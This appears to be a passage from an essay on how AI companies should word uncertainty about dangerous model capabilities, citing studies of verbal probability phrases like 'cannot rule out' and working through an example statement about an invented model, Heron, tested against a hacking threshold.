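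People may use the word "possible" to describe an extreme outcome rather than a likely one. In *Verbal Probabilities*, Teigen, Juanchich and Filkukova asked how long it was "possible" for a laptop battery to last, given a sample that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. People tended to choose high or maximal values, even though these were unlikely. Someone who says it is "possible" that a model could help make a dangerous virus may likewise be describing the worst case, while a listener takes it as the expected one.

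Whether a phrase is positive or negative also affects what people do. Gu, Honda and colleagues note in *The rational side of decision “bias” based on verbal probabilities* that people generally take more risks after hearing positive phrases such as "likely" than after negative ones such as "doubtful". When the phrase describes a danger, one would expect the reverse, because a positive phrase draws attention to the danger and so gives people a reason for caution.

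"Cannot rule out" probably draws readers' attention to the possibility that a model is dangerous, because its two negatives cancel out. "We have no definitive evidence" can describe the same test results, but it draws attention to the possibility that the model is safe. OpenAI used both phrases when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. That was fairer than using either alone, though the two together still don't give readers a probability.

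### Studies of "cannot rule out"

No published experiment appears to have tested how the general public understands "cannot rule out", or how anyone understands it in a statement about AI. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where pathologists use the phrase in reports on tissue samples.

*Communicating uncertainty in pathology reports* (Jaber, Ammar and Sughayer, 2024) surveyed seven pathologists and 29 other doctors at a cancer centre in Jordan. They rated how certain a diagnosis sounded on a scale from 1 to 10. The pathologists gave "cannot rule out" an average of 5.2. The other doctors gave it an average of 4.5, with answers ranging from 1 to 10. Libre Pathology's *Pathology reports* (2017), a wiki page, cites an earlier study in which the phrase scored 55 out of 100.

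Jaber and colleagues also found that most doctors would start treatment after reading "cannot exclude" but not after "cannot rule out", although the two phrases mean the same thing. The doctors may have been weighing the treatments rather than responding to the wording, because the "cannot exclude" example concerned a fungal infection and the "cannot rule out" example concerned pancreatic cancer. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers may interpret likelihood words differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. This is a problem for any company that uses the same phrase for minor and catastrophic risks.

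There is also a little evidence about how often hedged diagnoses are right. *Likelihood of Neoplasia for Diagnoses Modified by Probability Terms*, a study of lymph node samples from dogs and cats, found that two of seven diagnoses with "cannot rule out" were accurate (29%). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 71%. Diagnoses with five other common hedges, including "possible" and "suspicious", were accurate 74% to 87% of the time, depending on the hedge.

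So doctors tend to put the phrase near the middle of the scale, but they disagree greatly about where it belongs. Ordinary readers see it less often, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to do better.

### The case against numbers

A number can make a guess look like a measurement. If one expert puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 5% and another at 65%, a company that publishes the average, 35%, is reporting a figure that neither expert believes.

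Vague thresholds can also make disagreement about a word look like uncertainty about a model. Suppose three experts agree that a model can break into about ten well-protected systems, and the threshold requires "many". One expert thinks "many" means five and puts the chance that the model meets the threshold at 90%. Another thinks it means ten and puts the chance at 50%. The third thinks it means 50 and puts the chance at 1%. The average is 47%, which looks like great uncertainty about the model, even though the experts disagree only about what "many" means.

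Budescu and colleagues recommend defining the event as precisely as possible before attaching a probability to it. They also think a statement should be as precise as the evidence behind it. In advice to the IPCC (2016), Budescu proposed letting authors narrow "likely" to, for example, 65–75% when the data justify it. Readers noticed the difference in precision in the Illinois experiment, where people who saw narrow ranges gave a spread of 11 percentage points for "very likely" and people who saw wide ranges gave a spread of 23.

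Giving a range with reasons therefore answers much of the objection that numbers imply false precision. The company should also explain whether the range shows how far its experts disagree or how unsure they are as a group. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that experts write down their own views before discussing them, because groups tend to converge and become overconfident. If the experts can't honestly give a range narrower than 5–95%, it is better to follow the IPCC's approach and describe only the evidence and how much the experts agree.

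However, a probability range doesn't make a vague threshold clear. A company that hasn't decided what "many" means should define it before giving a range, or give a probability for something it can define.

Using vague words instead of numbers can also add uncertainty that the evidence doesn't contain. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* examined scan reports for suspected appendicitis. When reviewers reassessed only the wording of the reports, not the scans, the share they classed as indeterminate fell from 15.5% to 12.0%, which means more than a fifth of the apparent uncertainty came from the wording.

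*The rules of actionable reporting*, a guide for radiologists, distinguishes honest uncertainty from hedging, which it defines as "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment". It adds that hedging doesn't seem to protect radiologists from liability. The distinction applies equally to AI companies, though their lawyers may not be persuaded by the point about liability because the companies have different legal duties.

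### One result, stated three ways

Suppose a company is testing an invented model called Heron for dangerous hacking ability. It could publish a bare statement:

> We cannot rule out that Heron has reached our hacking threshold.

Readers can infer little except that the company is unsure. Many will probably guess that the chance is about even, and some will guess close to 0% or 100%.

The company could instead give a probability range and its confidence in the evidence:

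> We think Heron probably has not reached our hacking threshold. We put the chance that it has at 20–40%, and the chance that it has not at 60–80%. We have low confidence in this estimate because we have done few tests.

With this range, readers can decide whether to prepare. Suppose early preparations would cost a hospital $100,000 and save it $1 million if Heron has the ability. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance is above 10% ($100,000 ÷ $1 million), so the hospital should start even if the bottom of the range is right. A business that would have to spend $600,000 for the same saving should wait, because its break-even point of 60% is above the range. If the cost were $300,000, the break-even point would be 30%, which is inside the range, so the business would need to know more.

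But readers can't tell what Heron did in the tests, who made the estimate or when to expect a better one. A full statement would include all of this:

> On 4 March, we put the chance that Heron has reached our hacking threshold at 20–40%, so it probably has not. We have low confidence in this estimate. The threshold is the ability to break into many well-protected systems without human help, where "many" means at least five of 20 systems that we listed before testing. Heron has tried six so far and broken into one. Our previous model broke into none of those six. Both models had 48 hours per system, and we tested versions without refusal training. Eight experts, four of them from outside the company, wrote down their estimates before discussing them. Six estimates were between 20% and 40%, one was 15% and one was 75%. The expert who said 75% pointed out that Heron came within one step of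 breaking into two more systems, but the others thought the missing step was the hardest. If Heron breaks into at least four of the remaining 14 systems, we will conclude that it has reached the threshold. If it fails on the next eight, we will lower our estimate to below 5%. We will publish an update on 18 March, even if we have not finished testing.

The probability comes first because many people will read only the opening sentence or a headline based on it. People who read further can disagree with the company on specific points. Someone who thinks breaking into two such systems is already dangerous can see that Heron is halfway to that threshold. Someone who finds the dissenting expert's argument convincing can use a higher number. The business with the 30% break-even point can decide whether to wait two weeks for the update.

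The full statement also makes it harder for the company to redefine "many" after seeing the results. If Heron reaches the threshold, that won't prove the estimate wrong, since things with a 30% chance happen fairly often. But if the company gives similar estimates for ten models and seven of them reach their thresholds, readers will have good reason to think the company underestimates the danger.
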